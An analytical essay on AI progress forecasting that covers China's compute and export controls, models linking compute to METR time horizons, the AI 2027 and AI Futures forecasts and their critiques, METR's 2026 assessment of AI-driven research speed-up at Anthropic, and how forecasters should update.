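The release also went against a well-known forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and expected open-source models to fade. A scorecard published two years later under the same title graded eight of the essay's main predictions. Three were on track, and the one about open-source models was the clearest miss. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* cites R1 as an example of Chinese open models closing in on American ones released only months before.

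R1 was a level jump for forecasts of the best Chinese model or the best open model. For forecasts of the best model in the world, it was at most a news shock about how quickly others could follow, because OpenAI's o1 already existed and R1 did not raise the world record.

The release of R1 in January 2025 was weak evidence about the export controls in force at the time. DeepSeek had used H800s for its language model, which the first export rule allowed Chinese companies to buy. The second rule ended those sales in October 2023, but DeepSeek still had its chips. R1 therefore showed what a good lab could do with chips that the first rule had allowed.

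Investors also seem to have misjudged demand. When a lab finds a cheaper way to train a model, it can spend less on the same ability or spend the same amount on more ability, and developers mostly chose more ability. Nvidia's value later recovered and reached $5.14 trillion, about 50% more than a year earlier.

#### Efficiency and copying

Better algorithms can keep effective compute rising even when the supply of chips does not grow. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, a company that gets no new chips can do as much with its existing chips after one year as it could previously have done with 3.5 times as many. A Chinese lab can get some of these improvements from published research and open models.

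A lab under export controls can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of the labs' talent, their skill at exploiting loopholes in the controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. It considers the controls themselves very successful. Anthropic competes with these labs and has an interest in strict controls, so its account needs independent support.

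Distillation copies an existing model, so it can help a lab follow the leader but not overtake it. A lab that is short of chips may have a roughly constant lag as long as it can keep copying, but may fall further behind every year if it can't. A forecaster who observes a constant lag should therefore consider what would happen if the leading labs stopped outsiders from copying their models.

### AI 2027's forecast for China

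The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that in 2026 China would have about 12% of the world's AI computing power and that its best models would be about six months behind the best American ones. It also forecast that by the middle of that year, China's government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority.

The project's team graded these forecasts in August 2026. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate but admitted they did not have a good sense of the true figure. They thought a six-month lag was roughly right. The political forecast had apparently failed, since they thought they would have heard about a merger that large. They did not grade their forecast for the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data.

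Whether the 12% forecast was right depends on which chips count as China's. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, or about 8% with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips added. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is 14%. The team could therefore keep its forecast without having learned much. A forecast with a clear definition of which chips count would be easier to grade.

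*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argued that AI 2027's forecast of chip production had essentially ignored China, although Huawei's new system could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years. So far the omission has made little difference to the forecast of China's share of the world's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies' own chips provide about a third of China's computing power but less than 5% of the world's.

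#### How many months?

The AI Futures Project's team also cited an analysis that put China about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They suspected that the index understates the gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so if China were only four months behind, it should have had an equally strong model by August, and they did not think it did.

The lag in months between a leader and a follower depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap in points. A 5-point gap on the ECI is ten months at 6 points a year and a little over four months at 14. If the leader speeds up, the lag in months can therefore shrink even if the follower is as many points behind as before. Someone forecasting the effect of a new rule should track the gap in both points and months.

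#### A forecast that depended on one decision

One forecaster estimated that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of this would come from legally imported H200s and about 25% from Huawei's chips.

Without the H200s, about 128,000 remain, which is below the interval's lower bound. The forecast therefore assigned very little probability to H200 sales not happening. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its figure for legal purchases because they were still unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators. By late November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether.

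A mixture of two scenarios would have represented the uncertainty about H200 sales better than one wide interval. The scenario with H200 sales would have been centred on 320,000 chips, and the one without them on 128,000. The weight on the first would have been the probability that both the US and Chinese governments allowed the sales, and the second would have had the remaining weight. Chinese approval mattered too, as was clear from the H20 in 2025.

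### From computing power to time horizons

Forecasting how a chip shortage would affect AI capabilities requires a rule that relates them to computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive one for METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

#### The equations

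The model starts with two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is the training computation C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C).

The second is that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computation of their own, E:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

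Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can only stay constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, that means

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

Algorithms therefore improve steadily only while the computation for experiments keeps growing.

The growth of the time horizon is

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A),

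where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training computation with the same algorithms. If training and experiments both grow at the same rate g as total research computation, then

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The time horizon and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was also constant and assume it will stay constant. Under that assumption, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power.

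They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. These values imply that a 10% increase in the growth rate of computing power raises the growth rate of the time horizon by 10%, and that each doubling of computing power comes with about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon. OpenAI's computing power and the time horizon of its models have grown at nearly the same rate.

#### A small test

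If γ is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against training computation should be a straight line for models trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured those of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

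One common slope explained 91% of the variation within model families and benchmarks, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of computation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, so some sizes used their computation more efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

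The test supports a steady relation within a family, but it covers only two families, and neither contains reasoning models. It also doesn't test the second assumption, about how algorithms improve. The model's implied rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, matches an earlier estimate, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

#### Later milestones slip further

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's plans for spending on computation up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. In those plans, computing power grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that growth would continue at the 2029 to 2030 rate afterwards.

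AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing power kept growing at the old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that milestone comes later. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate. A milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began would take three years, a delay of two years. One that was three years away would take nine, a delay of six. Any milestone that AI reaches before the slowdown is not delayed.

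The delays would be longer if the relation between computation and time horizon flattens, as it appeared to for the largest models in the test. In a version with a curved line, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

#### A worked example

Suppose the best time horizon at 50% reliability is 17 hours and doubles every four months. Reaching a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) then takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. If computing power grows half as fast, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 26 months.

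Other shocks to computing power have quite different effects:

| Shock | Months to a one-month time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Growth in computing power halves now, for good | 26 |
| Growth halves after six months, for good | 20 |
| Growth halves for one year, then recovers | 19 |
| Half of all chips disappear, then growth continues as before | 17 |

Permanently halving the growth rate is a change of pace, and it delays a milestone twice as far away by twice as long. Halving it for one year is an interruption, which delays every later milestone by six months. Losing half of all chips is a negative level jump. It delays milestones by less than four months, because computing power and algorithms normally grow fast enough to make up the loss in that time.

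This helps explain why export controls can sharply cut China's supply of computing power without putting its labs several years behind. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of the leader's training computation but equally good algorithms. With γ at 0.45, the leader's time horizon is about 2.8 times as long as the lab's, a difference of 1.5 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lab is six months behind, which is close to the gap that AI 2027 forecast. If the lab's algorithms were also worse because it could run fewer experiments, the lag would be about a year.

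The same arithmetic gives a rough upper estimate of the delay from the November 2026 rule. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up 36% of China's computing power. Losing all of them and replacing none would set Chinese companies back by one to two and a half months. The effect on new models would be smaller if, as ChinaTalk thinks, these companies mostly do not use rented chips for large training runs. The rule would matter more if it also slowed the growth of China's computing power for years.

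### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

The most contested assumption is that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments and not on the amount of research labour. If AI systems become good enough to do AI research, the supply of labour could grow very quickly. They might then improve algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and this cycle, called a *software-only singularity*, could continue without any new chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes this possibility and would stop being accurate once it began.

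In another version of the model, both labour and computation contribute to new algorithms. This version uses earlier estimates for OpenAI, in which labour has a weight of about two-thirds and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked example, 13 months would become 24 instead of 26.

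That difference is small because human staff grows slowly. If AI systems instead increased effective research labour tenfold every year, then with the same weights, algorithms would improve more than fourfold a year even without growth in computing power. A permanent freeze on chips would then slow progress considerably, but the time horizon would still double about once a year.

This calculation may be too optimistic about labour, because it assumes that more researchers can always make up for fewer experiments. If a thousand AI researchers are waiting for the same chips to test their ideas, another nine thousand may add little. The disagreement is about how well thinking can replace experiments, and the record so far doesn't settle it, because the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together. The AI Futures Model gives automated research a much larger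 role.

A second problem is that the time horizon's growth sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, without a comparable acceleration in computing power. If new methods can change the pace on their own, they could also offset a shortage of chips, and a lack of new methods during a shortage could make it look more harmful than it is.

The faster trend also makes the published dates too late. If the time horizon doubled every four months from about 15 hours in April 2026, it would reach one month by the summer of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. The ratio between growth in computing power and growth in time horizons is more useful than the dates, because a forecaster can apply it to any trend.

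### Taiwan and funding

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. Forecasters have worked out how this might affect AI progress, but often without saying how likely it is. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, describes China cutting off Taiwanese chips in its scenarios, but deliberately doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

One reader of AI 2027 calculated the effect of a war that left the scenario's leading company with a fixed amount of computing power. At 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, the company would have done about 4 × 10²⁸ operations by May 2030. In the scenario, it reaches that total by March 2027, so the war would delay it by about three years. If the company merged with its American rivals and tripled its computing power, by then it would instead have reached the scenario's level for October 2027. This forecast is conditional on the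 war, so using it in an overall forecast also requires an estimate of the war's probability.

Forecasters more often allow for a gradual slowdown in investment. Whitfill and colleagues did so using OpenAI's spending plans. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It projected that slower growth in training computation and staff would delay later milestones further. Both forecasts treat the slowdown as the expected path, and their figures don't represent the chance that investors suddenly withdraw.

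In such a funding collapse, labs would have to cut staff as well as chip orders, so the version of the model that includes labour would give the full 50% reduction in growth, rather than the 45% it gives for a chip cutoff. But existing chips would keep working and chip factories would still exist, so growth could recover when money returned. A funding collapse is therefore more naturally represented as an interruption, while the destruction of Taiwan's factories could lower the pace for many years.

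To include both, a forecaster can give each event a hazard rate and a path for computing power, then convert that path into a time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web app that does the conversion. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away, or 24 months at the current pace. A chip cutoff has a hazard rate of 5% a year and permanently reduces growth to a quarter of its current rate. A funding collapse has a hazard rate of 10% a year and halves growth for two years. These numbers are only illustrations. Taking each shock separately and leaving out all other uncertainty gives:

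| | No shock possible | Chip cutoff possible | Funding collapse possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shock within 24 months | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Median time to the milestone | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 90th percentile | 24 months | 24 months | 35 months |
| 95th percentile | 24 months | 59 months | 36 months |

The chip cutoff has no effect on the median or the 90th percentile, but it moves the 95th by almost three years. On average it delays the milestone by three and a half months. The funding collapse is more likely but can't cause a delay of more than a year. A forecast that gives only a median would show neither risk, and an 80% interval, which ends at the 90th percentile, would show only the funding collapse.

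## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, puts that possibility at the centre of its forecasts. It uses simulations to estimate when AI will replace a leading lab's programmers, and then its researchers.

AI 2027 depicts faster AI progress than most of its authors expected. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that, while the team was still writing, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 for an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. The announcement suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

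### How a simulation produces a date

The dates come from running a model many times. At the start of each run, the computer draws a random value for every uncertain parameter, such as how quickly the time horizon is doubling or how much harder new ideas become to find. It then calculates one path of progress:

1. Computing power and research staff grow at assumed rates.
2. They produce better algorithms, so effective compute grows.
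3. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and research.
4. Better AI adds to the research effort, which speeds up step 2.

Each run gives a date for every milestone it reaches. The median forecast for a milestone is the date by which half of the runs have reached it.

Because each run keeps the same parameters throughout, the forecast behaves like a scenario mixture with a very large number of smooth futures. A run can change pace when the feedback in step 4 becomes strong, and it can include a gradual slowdown in chip supply if the forecaster puts one into step 1. But no run includes an unexpected event, such as a lab suddenly discovering a better training method, a war cutting off Taiwan's chips, or a government ordering a halt. The simulations also can't produce news shocks, since they model what AI can do and not what people know about it.

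A simulation run with fast parameters can partly stand in for a breakthrough, but progress in it is usually fast from the start. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke the trend. That December, Kokotajlo wondered whether to include a yearly chance that new methods would change the trend's slope, which would have added regime switching to the simulations.

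### Two curves in the first model

The April 2025 model forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that a leading lab's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. In the central case, the horizon started at 15 minutes and its first doubling took 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

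Both forecasters divided most of their probability about equally between two curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On the faster-than-exponential one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α months.

With T at 4.5 and α at 0.1, the total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed. Counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out any speed-up from automated research, the two curves give:

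| Starting time horizon | Doublings to ten years | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| About 1 second | 26.3 | 118 months | 42 months |

On the second curve, starting with an AI a thousand times less capable delays the superhuman coder by only five months.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model, objecting that the faster curve reaches infinity on a date that does not depend on how capable AI is today. One reader had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the team's code and still got a median of 2035, with the most likely date in mid-2026.

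titotal also argued that the team had no good evidence for this particular curve, since many others rise faster than an exponential. The team had fixed the 10% shrinkage without any uncertainty, although the results depended heavily on it. METR's faster doubling since 2024 could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. And one of the team's arguments pointed the wrong way. Labs had begun to release models sooner after training, which makes public progress look faster than progress inside the labs. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

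The authors replied in detail later that year and disagreed with most of the critique. They thought they should have given the faster curve more weight than their original 45%. An AI that beats people at tasks of any length has no finite time horizon, so the horizon must reach infinity at some finite level of effective compute. They also expected later doublings to be easier, because going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year one requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

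The argument from infinity is sound if AI does eventually surpass people at tasks of every length. But it doesn't show that doublings were already getting shorter in 2025, or that they shrink by 10% each time. The curve's shape over the next few years is still a matter of judgement, and a forecast date in the 2020s depends on that judgement.

titotal was right about the code. When run backwards, the model had fitted past progress poorly, mainly because of a bug in how it estimated the research speed-up from AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections, including some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the team itself, moved the median on Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each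 critic $500.

The forecast moved by 27 months even though AI had not changed. The random draws represented uncertainty about the parameters but not the chance that the model contained mistakes.

titotal's broader point was that people should not base life decisions on such a weakly supported model. Lifland replied that they can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if only that it is far away. He considered a flawed model more useful than intuition alone.

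### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025 the team released a new model with new milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the team calls *research taste*. The company no longer needs human researchers.
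- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

With Lifland's central settings and the faster curve, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two years of the difference arose because automation has a smaller effect in the new model before AI can take over all coding. The old model wrongly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

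Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year to the forecast. Including the computation needed for experiments added another, and new parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons, added one more. The team said these modeling changes had shifted its views more than new evidence about AI had.

After AI takes over research, the outcome depends mainly on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the typical December run, if only research taste improved, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so the acceleration faded. In 38% of runs, the doublings got shorter. Two runs with similar dates for the SAR can therefore have very different dates for later milestones.

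#### Adjustments by hand

The forecasters adjust the simulation's results before publishing them. In December, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030 and widened the distribution in both directions. Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model and was glad he had once that model's errors became known.

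Brendan Halstead, who joined the published forecasts in August 2026, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

A scenario mixture could produce the same reduction. It would assign 86% of the weight to the simulation and 14% to a future in which no Automated Coder arrives before 2030 and there is only a 20% chance that one exists by 2035. The overall probabilities would then be 60% for 2030 and 80% for 2035. With this format, a forecaster could update the 14% as evidence comes in, and it would be clear what kind of future that weight represents.

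Halstead and Lifland mostly treated unknown factors as sources of delay. This is reasonable for a milestone that many obstacles could delay, but a model can also omit factors that speed up progress. Kokotajlo's wider distribution allowed for both delays and accelerations.

### The forecasts move earlier in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the changes to METR's revised measurements and to new models staying on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

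Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So a substantial part of his revision came from a judgement about how capable an AI would need to be, rather than how fast AI was progressing.

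By August the team wanted to depend less on that judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team preferred, extrapolates the trend in *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers.

The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

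There was little evidence for these numbers. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who benefited most from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and surveys of them implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for the unusually strong Mythos Preview. Using 3.5 months instead of five moves the date from May 2028 to November 2027.

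After the full simulations and adjustments by hand, the forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. He had chosen the parameters without first calculating what they implied. But he chose all of them himself, and the three methods share the same simulation of computing power and automated research, so an error in that simulation would affect all three.

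### "As fast as technically feasible"

In August the authors also made their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the authors realised that they had barely thought about this and that some of them had been assuming no slowdowns. They decided that forecasting what would happen at full speed was more informative than trying to estimate how likely various slowdowns were.

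Forecasting progress without a deliberate slowdown makes sense for a group that advises people on whether to slow AI down, because a government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one. But other readers usually want to know when AI will actually reach a milestone, and the published dates are no longer estimates of that. Suppose the chance of an Automated Coder by some date is 50% at full speed and 10% after a deliberate slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 38%, so a reader who takes the published 50% as the overall probability overestimates it by 12 percentage points.

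Leaving out slowdowns probably matters most for early dates, since rapid progress may itself prompt one. The forecasts are also harder to score because they assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and if it succeeds, nobody will learn whether its forecast was right. Even without a government-ordered slowdown, people could disagree about whether a lab that held back a model for two months of safety tests met the assumption.

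Finally, the change makes the dates reported in August hard to compare with those reported before. In August, anyone who had previously allowed for slowdowns would report an earlier date even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

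METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

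A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the report, reasons that if training computation keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms, which must then improve roughly two to three times as fast.

If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now multiply research labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding alone had been a factor of two.

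#### News to whom?

The report was a news shock, since Anthropic already had most of the information. The company's public risk report in August described a clear speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2x and called a figure above 2x plausible. METR staff thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

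In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks before the report. He therefore made only a minor update. The report was a large surprise to Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

#### How strong is the evidence?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check most of that evidence. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its staff were very unsure how to combine it.

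The public measurement is sensitive to the method. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

It is also hard to tell a level jump from a change of pace. From public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump with no change of pace, but Mowshowitz thinks the internal models in METR's graph rule this out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one also fits well. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace has recently doubled but was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

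Some of the speed-up may have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. But two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

These doubts change how surprising the report should be. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from METR's estimates. This matches 80% of a doubling in pace on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.5 if the pace rose 1.6-fold, and 1.3 if it rose 1.4-fold. The last result is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

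### Keeping the runs that fit

Five days after METR's report, all the forecasters in the AI Futures update said the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Until then, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of the SAR before 2029.

The team described a 1.7-fold speed-up as five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, they had estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, but that estimate used a different measure. On research speed-up alone, the team had thought reality was well behind the scenario, whereas METR's estimate put it ahead.

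Their model had given this a low probability. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August simulations gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026, which is a log score of about −3.2. The others' settings scored worse.

To revise the forecast, the authors kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. Among the remaining runs, the median date for the SAR was February 2027, only three months away. They also tried simpler extrapolations:

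| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift per ECI point, continued | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's shift towards automated tasks, continued | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift, continued | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates should be too late if the feedback is strong. On the other hand, staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The methods also rely heavily on data from a single company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

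#### What the filter assumes

Discarding runs that don't fit is a legitimate form of Bayesian updating if the model is right. But when a result had less than a 4% chance under the model, it could be an unlikely run, an error in the model, or an error in the measurement, and the filter accounts only for the first possibility.

Suppose that before the report a forecaster was 90% sure of the model, under which a speed-up of 1.7 or more had a 4% chance. They saw a 10% chance that the model was seriously flawed, in which case such a speed-up had a 30% chance. If they accept METR's estimate, the probability of a flaw rises to 45%, so the surviving runs should get only about half the weight in the new forecast.

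The possibility of measurement error, however, weakens the evidence for a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Someone who fully trusted the model would have started with odds of 24 to 1 against a speed-up that large. To bring those odds to even, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. The redacted evidence may be that strong, but the public graph, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, probably isn't.

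The surviving runs are also unusual, because they usually need extreme values for several parameters to reach 1.7 by November, and those values make progress accelerate very rapidly afterwards. If a jump like Mythos or a wave of hiring caused part of the real speed-up, the surviving runs will reproduce that part through the feedback loop and predict too much acceleration.

When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because runs chosen only for the right speed in November were typically accelerating faster than the two estimates together imply. The surviving runs usually had AI matching the research taste of a median researcher by September. That prediction can at least be checked, and in preliminary results the evaluation group P-Zero Research had found Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on the group's own tests of research taste.

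Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had failed, including wrong parameters and missing mechanisms, but reached no strong conclusions. Until they do, it would be safer to treat the filtered simulations as one scenario in a mixture. Other scenarios could include a one-time jump, and a faster pace that stays constant instead of compounding.

Another approach is to ask which part of the feedback loop the evidence concerns. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, labour and computation together produce research progress, and that progress makes AI more capable. Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.

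He made only a minor update to the second link. A doubling of progress contradicts the view that a shortage of computation would already have prevented it, but the shortage could still become serious later. A forecaster who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should conclude that progress has become easier, which strengthens the third link. This approach makes the assumptions visible, whereas the filter changes all the parameters at once, according to how the model connects them.

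### Should a forecast drift?

A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to raise a probability next month, they already have a reason to raise it today. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of the SAR by some date. They think a coming report has a 20% chance of showing a large speed-up, which would raise their forecast to 70%. A report without one must then lower it to 20%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. A forecaster who would move to 70% if the report showed a large speed-up but stay at 30% if it didn't breaks this rule.

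The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If the hazard rate is constant at 0.2 a year, the median is always about three and a half years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without the event. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median can drift predictably in this way. A median that moves later is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, unless it moves by more than one year per year.

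Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2028 to 2030 between April and December 2025, although the two dates were for slightly different milestones. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose own forecast was more conservative, describes how three of the AI 2027 authors drifted towards its dates during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" to earlier dates, and they moved their forecasts earlier again in August and November.

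Three revisions in the same direction are not strong evidence of bias. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be in the same direction a quarter of the time. The forecasters also share data and a model, so their revisions aren't independent evidence. Their forecasts moved to later dates in 2025, which is evidence against a constant tendency to expect AI too late.

A second test of calibration is how much a forecaster's probabilities move. For any single yes-or-no event, the squared changes in a calibrated forecaster's probability should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the starting probability. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. If a forecaster goes from 50% to 30%, 55%, 25% and then 70%, the squared changes already add up to about 0.40. One such path may just reflect eventful news, but a forecaster who exceeds the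 expected total on question after question is overreacting.

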